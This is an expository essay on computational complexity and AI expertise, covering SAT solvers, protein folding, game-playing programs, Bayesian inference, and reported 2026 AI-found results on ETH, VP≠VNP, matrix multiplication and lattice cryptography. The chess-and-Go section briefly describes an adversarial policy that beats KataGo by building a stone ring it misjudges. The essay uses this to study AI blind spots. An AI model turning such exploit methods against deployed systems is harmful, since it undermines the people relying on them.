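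A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large random primes looks like one, since factoring the product appears much harder. With a one-way function f, anyone can generate as many hard problems with known answers as they like by choosing x at random, computing f(x), and asking someone else for an input that produces it.

### Five possible worlds

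In the same 1995 paper, Impagliazzo described five worlds, each consistent with what theorists have proved. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, an imaginary version of the teacher who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Grouse now wants to humiliate Gauss by giving him a problem he can't solve.

- In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it holds. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check.
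- In *Heuristica*, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, for every distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Hard instances exist, but finding them is hard too. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day.
- In *Pessiland*, some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can stump Gauss, but can't solve the problem himself. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the hard problems of this world as not structured enough to yield secure cryptography.
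- In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can set hard problems and know the answers. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel, is impossible.
- In *Cryptomania*, public-key cryptography works. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and settle on a problem that they can answer and Gauss can't.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world because nobody had broken the RSA cryptosystem, but he warned against treating this as an axiom.

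The sceptic needs a world in which expert problems are hard on average, such as Impagliazzo's Pessiland, Minicrypt or Cryptomania. But in each of these worlds, we know only that some NP problem is hard under some distribution. That problem might be factoring products of two random primes, which number theorists can't do either. Even in Cryptomania, the typical conjecture in algebra or question about a chemical reaction need not be hard in the same way. In Impagliazzo's description of Pessiland, general-purpose methods fail in most fields, and progress comes slowly, through a better understanding of each field and through unsatisfactory heuristics. He says this is how progress works in our world, which nonetheless has many experts.

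Heuristica supports the sceptic's opponents less than it appears to. Everything there is easy on average, but the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long somebody spent thinking it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as posing it, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time T to pose, it takes 2T to solve, so the second took 3T to reach and takes 6T to solve, and the third took 9T to reach. The twenty-first takes 3²⁰T to reach, or about 3.5 billion times T. Research mathematics does build on itself like this, so a long enough chain of discoveries could become infeasible even in Heuristica, which allows solving times to grow this way but doesn't require it.

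Theorists would like to rule out Heuristica by showing that if NP problems are easy on average, they are also easy in the worst case. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that any such proof would also settle the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that allows a fixed number of alternations, such as "is there a move that wins against every reply?". Even this weaker result is unproven. The main partial result, proved by Shuichi Hirahara in 2021, is that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then all instances of each can be solved in about 2^(n/log n) steps. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still infeasible.

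According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, nobody has yet found the right techniques for applying average-case theory to natural problems and distributions. So the average-case version of premise 2 has been neither proved nor refuted for any task that experts do, and the useful evidence comes from watching what happens when people try to solve hard problems.

### Learning from dead ends

Much of that evidence comes from SAT solvers, programs that take a formula and either find a satisfying assignment or prove none exists. Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again until it has satisfied every clause or made some clause false.

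If a formula contains the clauses (not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or not d), a solver might set a to true, guess values for twenty variables that appear in neither clause, and then set c to true. The first clause now requires d to be true, and the second requires it to be false. A solver that simply backtracked would change c, carry on, and reach the same contradiction for other combinations of the twenty variables, perhaps a million times in all. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to its cause by resolving the two clauses on d, which gives (not a or not c), and adds this new clause to the formula. It then jumps back over the twenty guesses to the point where it had set only a, and deduces that c is false.

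This works on formulas of astonishing size. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, describes solvers as almost routinely handling hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, and Li and Chung refer to real-world instances with tens of millions of variables and clauses. The proven guarantees are nowhere near this. Szeider (2022) works out the running-time bound for PPSZ, one of the best algorithms that comes with a proof. For 200 variables, at one step per nanosecond, it is about twice the age of the universe. (The algorithms in the announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis are no help in practice, because their constants are enormous.)

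The same solvers do badly on some very small formulas. Suppose each clause is made by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. With fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, nearly all large formulas of this kind are satisfiable, and with more than that, almost none are. Running times peak near this threshold, where a solver that can handle millions of variables in a chip design may fail on a formula with a few hundred.

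Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable above the satisfiability threshold need exponentially long resolution proofs of unsatisfiability. Clause-learning solvers in effect build resolution proofs, so these formulas are hard for them on average. The result relies on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to resolution. Satisfiable random formulas can be much easier. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, has solved some with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable.

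### Looking for the hidden structure

Most researchers think solvers exploit some structure that industrial formulas have and random ones lack, but identifying that structure has been surprisingly hard.

In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) review the main candidate explanations for why many industrial SAT formulas are easy to solve. Treewidth measures how far the network of connections in a formula is from being a tree. Formulas with small treewidth are provably easy, but many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are easy anyway. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave an easy formula. Small backdoors would explain a lot, but industrial formulas often have large ones, and backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time. Industrial formulas do tend to fall into loosely connected clusters, or communities, and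 this does correlate with solving speed. However, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT is still NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. This is plausible because a hard formula placed beside many separate easy ones has very clear communities but is no easier to solve than before.

Singh and her co-authors instead propose the *proofdoor*, which describes how a solver can reason through an unsatisfiable formula split into a sequence of chunks. The solver works on the first chunk and keeps only a summary of what it implies for the variables that later chunks share. It combines this summary with the second chunk to get a new summary, and continues until it reaches a contradiction at the last chunk. The resulting resolution proof is no longer than a polynomial times 3^(w+s), where w measures how tangled the chunks are and s is the number of lines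 in the previous summary that any new line depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, the bound is polynomial. The paper shows that this condition holds for formulas stating that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on 766 real hardware designs. For each design, they wrote 100 formulas asking whether the circuit could reach a bad state within 1 step, within 2 steps, and so on up to 100. Solving time grew linearly with the number of steps for 333 designs, polynomially but faster than linearly for 268, and exponentially for 148, with 17 unclassified. Treewidth couldn't explain the difference, because methods that exploit it would scale linearly on all of these designs. Community structure was equally clear in the linear and exponential cases.

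Proofdoors did separate the linear designs from the exponential ones. The solver usually built small summaries one after another on the linear designs, while the sampled summaries grew exponentially on the exponential ones. Scrambling an easy formula also led to larger summaries and slower solving. This is good evidence, but it covers one kind of industrial problem, and the researchers switched off several features that solvers normally use. The underlying theorem is about an idealised solver that always makes the right guesses. Singh and her co-authors also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether the family has proofs of polynomial length, so a complete description of the easy cases is probably unattainable.

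The results also contradict a lazy version of the reply to the sceptic, which assumes that problems are easy just because they come from the real world. Nearly a fifth of these designs, all from ordinary engineering benchmarks, scaled exponentially.

*Smoothed analysis* explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that if a little random noise is added to the numbers in any input, a version of the method runs in polynomial time on average. The bad inputs are so isolated that ordinary measurement error is enough to avoid them. This explanation does not carry over to logical formulas, which have no measurement error, and changing one "not" in a theorem usually produces a different theorem. Even for optimisation problems with numerical costs, René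 Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that smoothed analysis mostly helps where the problem is already easy for small whole numbers, which the travelling salesman problem is not.

### Nineteen vertices

A result from April 2026 shows what researchers do when a solver gets stuck. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that any large enough party contains either s people who all know one another or t people who are all strangers. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, studies parties that contain neither group but would contain one if any two strangers met or any two acquaintances forgot each other. Researchers knew of four such arrangements by 1982, when Grinstead and Roberts asked whether there were more.

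The team wrote the question as a SAT formula. For s = 4 and t = 5, they found that no arrangement with 18 or fewer people works. With 19 people, the solver had not finished after a day on one processor core. Nineteen people form 171 pairs, so there are 2¹⁷¹ (about 3 × 10⁵¹) possible sets of acquaintances.

The researchers then guessed that a solution would be *circulant*, meaning that everyone stands in a circle and whether two people know each other depends only on how far apart they are. A circle of 19 has nine possible distances, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. One of these works, with acquaintances at distances 4, 5, 6 and 8. A parallel solver later found the same arrangement without the hint.

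For larger t the formulas became unwieldy, so ChatGPT-5.1 Pro wrote special-purpose search code, which found circulant solutions for every t from 6 to 12. In all the examples the number of people was 6t − 11. After the researchers steered it somewhat towards the more promising ideas, the model found a rule for the distances that fitted every case, but it couldn't prove that the rule always works. A later version, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, proved that it does. Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote the argument out in detail, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned that into more than 1,000 lines of Lean. The theorem covers every t from 4 upwards.

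The result in this story covers a special case of the problem, one regular enough for a general argument. Mathematicians normally work this way. Nobody solved the general problem, or even a large instance of it. The case was also favourable because the small examples had a pattern that fits on one line. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports the mathematician Trefor Bazett's view that AI does far better in some fields, such as graph theory, than in others.

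### Protein folding

The best-known scientific example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does.

The standard hardness proof uses a drastically simplified model with only two kinds of amino acid, H for those that avoid water and P for those that don't. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own grid point and consecutive ones on neighbouring points. The best fold is the one with the most pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. They encoded a version of the bin-packing problem as a string of H's and P's, so that the H's can form a perfect cube only if the items fit into the bins.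 Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid that year.

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, solves a different problem. It takes the amino-acid sequence of a natural protein and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, and predicts the position of each atom in the folded shape. The relatives help because amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together. In the CASP14 competition of 2020, the organisers gave entrants sequences whose structures experimenters had found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

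AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls when a protein has few known relatives, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it gave confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found in 2022 that 94% of AlphaFold 2's predictions for such proteins matched one shape and missed the other. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA and drug-like molecules, but it sometimes predicts ordered structures for regions that have none.

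None of this conflicts with the NP-hardness proof, which is about finding the best fold for every possible string, including strings that encode bin-packing problems. Natural selection has filtered AlphaFold's inputs, because a protein that couldn't find its shape quickly would usually be useless to the cell and would tend to be eliminated. A molecule built to encode a hard bin-packing instance would probably get stuck in a bad fold. AlphaFold also predicts the fold that occurs in nature rather than searching for the lowest-energy one, and it does so using what it has learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out. Problems might be less tractable in a field that lacks either such a record or a filter like natural selection.

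### Chess and Go

Chess and Go have stronger hardness results, which don't depend on P ≠ NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n × n board, is complete for exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under Japanese rules. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably can't be solved in polynomial time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any of those, so generalised chess has no polynomial-time algorithm.

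Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The usual explanation, that the theorems don't apply to real boards because their size is fixed, is true but not very informative. A table of perfect moves would be a correct program for 19 × 19 Go, but it would need about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ entries. Fixed size does help in a smaller game, such as draughts on the 8 × 8 board, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved it and that perfect play leads to a draw.

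Chess and Go programs beat people because doing so takes much less than perfect play, so they can still make serious mistakes. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The attack sets up a large ring of stones that KataGo misjudges. A good human amateur learned the trick and used it successfully, although the attacking program loses to ordinary amateurs. So a system can be far better than any expert in the positions that normally arise and much worse in positions that an opponent has deliberately sought out. A sceptic can fairly object that science might contain many problems that expose similar weaknesses, though human experts have blind spots too.

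### Whether experts only approximate

A common reply to hardness results, that experts find good solutions rather than exact ones, works for some problems but fails for others, including one that many cognitive scientists have put at the centre of human reasoning.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with the probability of each given the ones that influence it. Inference means computing the probability of some quantities given observations of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. In outline, a 3-SAT formula with n variables can be encoded as a network in which a fair coin decides the value of each variable and a final quantity F is true when all the clauses are. The probability of F is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

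Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, so the difficulty isn't only in telling 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero, which no doctor needs to do. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error of less than 0.5, which is barely better than always guessing 0.5. We could use it to solve 3-SAT, starting by asking how likely the first variable is to be true, given that F is true. If F can be satisfied, an estimate of 0.5 or more means that the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. A lower estimate means that some satisfying assignment makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly and ask about the next one. After n questions we have a complete assignment, which is easy to check, and if it fails, F has no solution.

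Approximation has limits in other problems too. If each clause in a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, choosing values at random satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. But for long chains in the simplified model of protein folding, William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a fast method that always achieves at least three eighths of the best possible number of contacts on a three-dimensional grid. Anyone who argues that experts only approximate therefore has to show that the particular problem allows it.

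A better reply is that experts meet restricted inputs. Dagum and Luby's proof relies on networks that encode logical formulas, and on an observation that may have had almost no chance of occurring. In 1997 they published a fast approximation method for networks without probabilities very close to 0 or 1, at least when there are few observations.

*Parameterised complexity* makes this kind of reply precise. It measures an input by its size n and by a second number k that describes its structure, and looks for algorithms whose running time is exponential only in k. Suppose a museum has 1,000 junctions and wants to put cameras at 10 of them so that every corridor has a camera at one end or the other. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 junctions. But any unwatched corridor needs a camera at one of its two ends, so an algorithm can try both and repeat with another unwatched corridor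 until it has used all 10 cameras. That gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, however many corridors the museum has. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when k, here the number of cameras, is small.

Samer and Szeider (2021) survey the same approach for SAT in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability*. It also works for exact Bayesian inference, which takes time exponential in the network's treewidth but only linear in the number of variables. Researchers who hold the tractable cognition thesis, that human minds compute only what is feasible for them, often prefer this approach over approximation. But it requires evidence that the parameter k is small in the problems experts meet, and such evidence can be hard to find. In SAT research, several attractive parameters turned out to be large in formulas that solvers handle easily.

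### When the average is as bad as the worst case

The sceptic can cite a 1992 proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that, under the *universal distribution*, an algorithm's average running time is as bad as its worst-case time, up to a constant factor.

The universal distribution favours inputs with short descriptions. If the shortest program that prints a string is m bits long, the string has a probability of about 2⁻ᵐ. For any algorithm and any input size n, a short program can run the algorithm on all inputs of size n and print the one that takes longest. This program's length is some constant c, apart from the few bits needed to state n. So the worst input has at least about a 2⁻ᶜ share of the probability among inputs of size n, however large n is. If the algorithm takes exponential time on that input, its average time is at least a fixed fraction of an exponential, which is still exponential.

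This argument is stronger than it may look. The universal distribution naturally formalises the idea that simple things are more likely, and some theorists treat it as the ideal starting point for reasoning about the unknown. Mathematicians' questions, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, do have short descriptions, unlike random strings.

However, the constant can be tiny. If c is 1,000 bits, the worst input has a share of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the average may be low at sizes that anyone could handle. The universal distribution also doesn't account for how long it takes to produce an input from its description. The program that finds the worst case has to try every input of size n, which soon takes longer than the age of the universe as n grows. No person or efficient program could draw problems from this distribution, so Li and Vitányi's theorem doesn't rule out Heuristica. A short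 question might still be very hard even if nobody searched for a hard one. Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742, and nobody knows whether it is such a question or whether mathematicians have so far missed a manageable proof.

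## Lower bounds that rest on unproven assumptions

The NP-hardness of protein folding and of Bayesian inference limits algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and some other results that people cite against AI rest on stronger conjectures. The strength of each result as evidence therefore depends on how likely its conjecture is to be true. In the autumn of 2026, a conjecture that hundreds of papers relied on apparently turned out to be false.

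### Four assumptions and how they are related

Most conditional results use one of four conjectures.

- *P ≠ NP*: no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.
- The *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999: in the worst case, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least cⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than 1.
- The *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where clauses may have up to k variables. The guarantees for all known algorithms get closer to brute force as k grows, and SETH is the conjecture that nobody can avoid this. For any base below 2, say 1.99, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 1.99ⁿ steps.
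- *One-way functions exist*: some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs.

SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. The second implication is immediate, because every polynomial eventually falls below cⁿ. The first is harder to prove. One can split a long clause into clauses of three variables by adding new variables, but a k-SAT formula may have so many clauses that the new variables far outnumber the old ones. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed how to replace such a formula with a manageable number of formulas that have few clauses each. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would then give one for k-SAT for every k, so SETH would be false, but P ≠ NP could still be true.

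The existence of one-way functions also implies P ≠ NP. Suppose P = NP, and consider inverting an easily computed function f at the output y. Whether some input beginning with 1 gives y is an NP question, because the input itself is the certificate. Answering it quickly gives the first digit of an input, and asking the same question about longer beginnings gives the rest. This is why Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2023) lists the end of all cryptography among the possible consequences of resolving P versus NP, although a proof that P ≠ NP would not break any cryptography. Nobody knows how to derive either ETH or the existence of one-way functions from the other. ETH concerns the slowest instances, while one-way functions must be hard to invert on typical ones.

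None of the four assumptions has been proved, and theorists partly understand why. Proofs of circuit lower bounds have often relied on a property that random functions have and easily computed functions lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that any efficient test for such a property could also tell pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which would make the pseudorandom functions insecure. So if strong enough one-way functions exist, no "natural" proof, meaning one that relies on an efficiently testable property of this kind, can establish P ≠ NP.

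### The disproofs of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic published its own disproof within hours. Both companies say that an internal model found the central argument on 16 October, and Anthropic says that its model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* describes both papers. OpenAI's algorithm exactly counts the satisfying assignments of a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. This is more than disproving the hypothesis requires, since the count also shows whether any satisfying assignment exists.

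*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that each company claims a running time of 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. A running time of 2^(n/log n) qualifies, but 2^(n/1000) does not, because it is still exponential with a fixed base slightly above 1. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Both papers come with versions in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version certifies a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but one that still refutes ETH. A Lean check makes an error in the steps of the argument very unlikely, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. This matters for theorems about running time because they depend on how a "step" is defined. A machine that could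 multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step would solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps, so a careless definition could make a worthless theorem look like a breakthrough. Stefan Szeider, a SAT specialist at TU Wien, expects OpenAI's proof to survive but has pointed out that humans have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim.

Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising a review of OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. They work unpaid and without confidentiality agreements. OpenAI agreed to their conditions for taking part, which were that it release all the raw data and pay for an academic conference. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should take their participation as certification. They were still examining the proof at the start of November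 and planned to meet online before the end of the year.

Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Williams, who is on the review panel, would have preferred OpenAI to let a group of academics choose its members. The day before the announcement, an advisory group of mathematicians had said that companies should not make such choices themselves. The complaint about access and control is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt the result. Two rival companies reached it separately, both sets of proofs are public, and OpenAI's reviewers include the two who would have most reason to defend the hypothesis. By late November, Aaronson was calling the result a refutation, without qualification.

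### What loses its support

A lower bound that rests on a false assumption is unproven, but it may still be true. Suppose someone has translated 3-SAT into problem X without making the instances much larger. Under ETH, X takes exponential time. If ETH is false, the translation is still correct but no longer implies anything about how long X takes. X may have a subexponential algorithm, or it may be exponentially hard for some other reason.

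A faster algorithm for 3-SAT gives a faster algorithm for another problem X if X can be translated into 3-SAT, as many problems can. For example, three-colouring the points of any network, instead of the countries on a map, translates into a formula of 3n variables, where n is the number of points. If 3-SAT takes time 2^o(n), so does three-colouring. EPFL's entry on the hypothesis mentions a large group of problems linked in this way, so that a subexponential algorithm for one would give subexponential algorithms for all. OpenAI's counting algorithm would also speed up exact inference in Bayesian networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, where inference amounts to counting solutions.

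Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the algorithms researcher Daniel Lokshtanov told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

The best-known consequence for AI systems concerns *attention*, the operation by which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) compares each piece of a text with the others. A text of n pieces takes about n² comparisons. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can in general compute attention in time n^1.99, or any other power of n below 2, even if small errors are allowed.

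The proof goes through a simpler problem called *orthogonal vectors*. Given N rows of zeros and ones, the question is whether two of them never have a 1 in the same place. To translate k-SAT into this problem, the proof splits the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a row with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. If a row from one half and a row from the other never have a 1 in the same place, the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause. Comparing all pairs takes about (2^(n/2))² = 2ⁿ steps, the same as brute force. An algorithm that could find such a pair in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n), or 1.93ⁿ, steps for every k, and SETH would be false.

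Now that SETH appears to be false, this argument no longer supports the claim that orthogonal vectors takes quadratic time. But a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't provide one for orthogonal vectors, since the rows need not come from a formula. The conjecture that the problem takes nearly quadratic time could therefore still be true, and the bound on attention could still hold. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) found some independent evidence for the conjecture by showing that if it fails, there are surprisingly fast algorithms for two other problems on which researchers can barely improve on exhaustive search. This is weaker support than the bound had before. The bound was never a serious obstacle to reasoning, because quadratic time is polynomial. A text of a million pieces needs about 10¹² comparisons each time the network applies attention, which is a large but feasible number.

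The results that sceptics use most are NP-hardness proofs, which need only P ≠ NP, not ETH. The complexity theorist Leslie Goldberg says that the disproof of ETH has no direct bearing on whether P ≠ NP and does not count as progress towards settling it. Anyone who argued from NP-hardness before October can still do so, but can no longer use ETH to strengthen "no polynomial-time algorithm" to "exponential time".

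### An algorithm too slow to use

News reports disagree about when the new method starts to help. Voss cites Anthropic's own analysis for the claim that its algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables. Geekweek puts the crossover at 10 million or more. Nobody could even write down a formula with 10^10,000 variables, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. SAT solvers already handle industrial formulas with around 10 million variables, so Geekweek's figure sounds almost practical.

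With either figure, however, the new algorithm never beats brute force on a formula small enough to solve in practice. At the crossover, the two methods take equally long. If that happens at 10 million variables, both need 2^10,000,000 steps, a number with about three million digits, and larger formulas take longer still. Brute force is also a weak baseline, since the 1.33ⁿ algorithm for 3-SAT is faster on all but very small formulas.

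A hypothetical running time shows how a crossover can be so remote. The function 2^(C·n/log₂ n) is subexponential for any constant C, but it drops below 2ⁿ only when log₂ n exceeds C. That happens at about 10³⁰ variables if C = 100, and at about 10^10,000 if C = 33,219. A constant in the tens of thousands would not be surprising in a first proof of this kind, which is meant to settle a question about growth, and later versions may have smaller constants. Williams told AFP that the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings, while Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone.

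One of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was about encryption, and the company said it had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke. Apart from the constants, a reason to expect this is that writing the attack as a SAT formula makes the problem larger. Trying every 128-bit key takes at most 2¹²⁸ attempts, but the formula needs thousands of additional variables for the intermediate steps of the encryption. Even a large saving relative to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, can therefore leave the attacker worse off than trying every key. Impagliazzo agreed that the current result is no security threat but warned that extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

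### A lower bound for the permanent

Asymptotic lower bounds can be equally remote from practice. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits, and OpenAI published another later that day. Both settle a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, usually written VP ≠ VNP. VP consists of the families of moderate-degree polynomials that small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, one for each way of setting some of the variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP in most number systems, so the two classes differ if it has no small circuits.

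OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker than Anthropic's, with an exponent of order (log n)^(5/4) instead of (log n)^(4/3). Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar methods. Both compress a circuit in some highly non-trivial way and finish with diagonalisation, the technique of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He expects that diagonalisation is how they get past Razborov and Rudich's barrier.

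Anthropic's Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP runs to about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. It has passed three independently written proof checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Aaronson treats the result as slight evidence for P ≠ NP. The disproofs of ETH had lowered his confidence in that conjecture from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

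This does little to limit reasoning. Suppose a manager has 30 workers and 30 jobs, and a table with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. The manager needs only one of those ways, and fast algorithms for finding one have existed for decades. If she wants a rough count, she can estimate it in polynomial time by random sampling, to within 1% or any other margin, as Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001. The exact count for a table of this size takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop can do easily. The new lower bound, with its hidden constant set to 1, would require about 320 operations, fewer than the table's 900 entries. For much larger tables the exact count is out of reach, but no one has identified an expert skill that depends on it.

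### A lower bound for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is more relevant to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. The textbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. The only known lower bound on the exponent was 2, since the product has n² entries. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

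Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a proof by contradiction. The proof starts from a network that finds repeated items by sorting a list and comparing neighbours. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into a single small network. That network would be smaller than the known minimum size for any network that checks many lists for repeats.

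*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any arithmetic circuit for the product of two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Unlike the bound for the permanent, this one has no hidden constant. For 2 × 2 matrices it gives three multiplications, although the true minimum is seven, and it exceeds n² only when n is above 16. For n = 10,000 it gives 5 × 10⁸, while the textbook method uses 10¹² multiplications, 2,000 times as many. The bound therefore leaves room, in principle, for software that uses the textbook method to become far more efficient at that size. It also doesn't prevent a network from doing anything that it already does.

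The Lean version covers only circuits without division, while the paper also allows division. For the real and complex numbers this gap is probably harmless, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division can't reduce the number of multiplications needed for expressions of this kind. When OpenAI released the paper, nobody had announced an independent review, and OpenAI describes its mathematical manuscripts as research material that still needs checking. Kasanmascheff also mentions a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which contradicts the paper's claim. Aaronson now assumes that proofs released by OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, which seems reasonable for the part that Lean has checked.

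### Weaknesses in cryptography

Researchers often support the assumption that one-way functions exist by pointing to candidates that have withstood attack. Some of the most important candidates come from *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location appears to be hard in so many dimensions, even for quantum computers. Cryptographers often use *structured* lattices, whose grids follow a repeating pattern, because they allow much shorter keys.

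On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024 to protect data against future quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than earlier attacks only at key sizes far larger than any in use. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that at real sizes it is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". Three independent researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits. That is about 10³⁰¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

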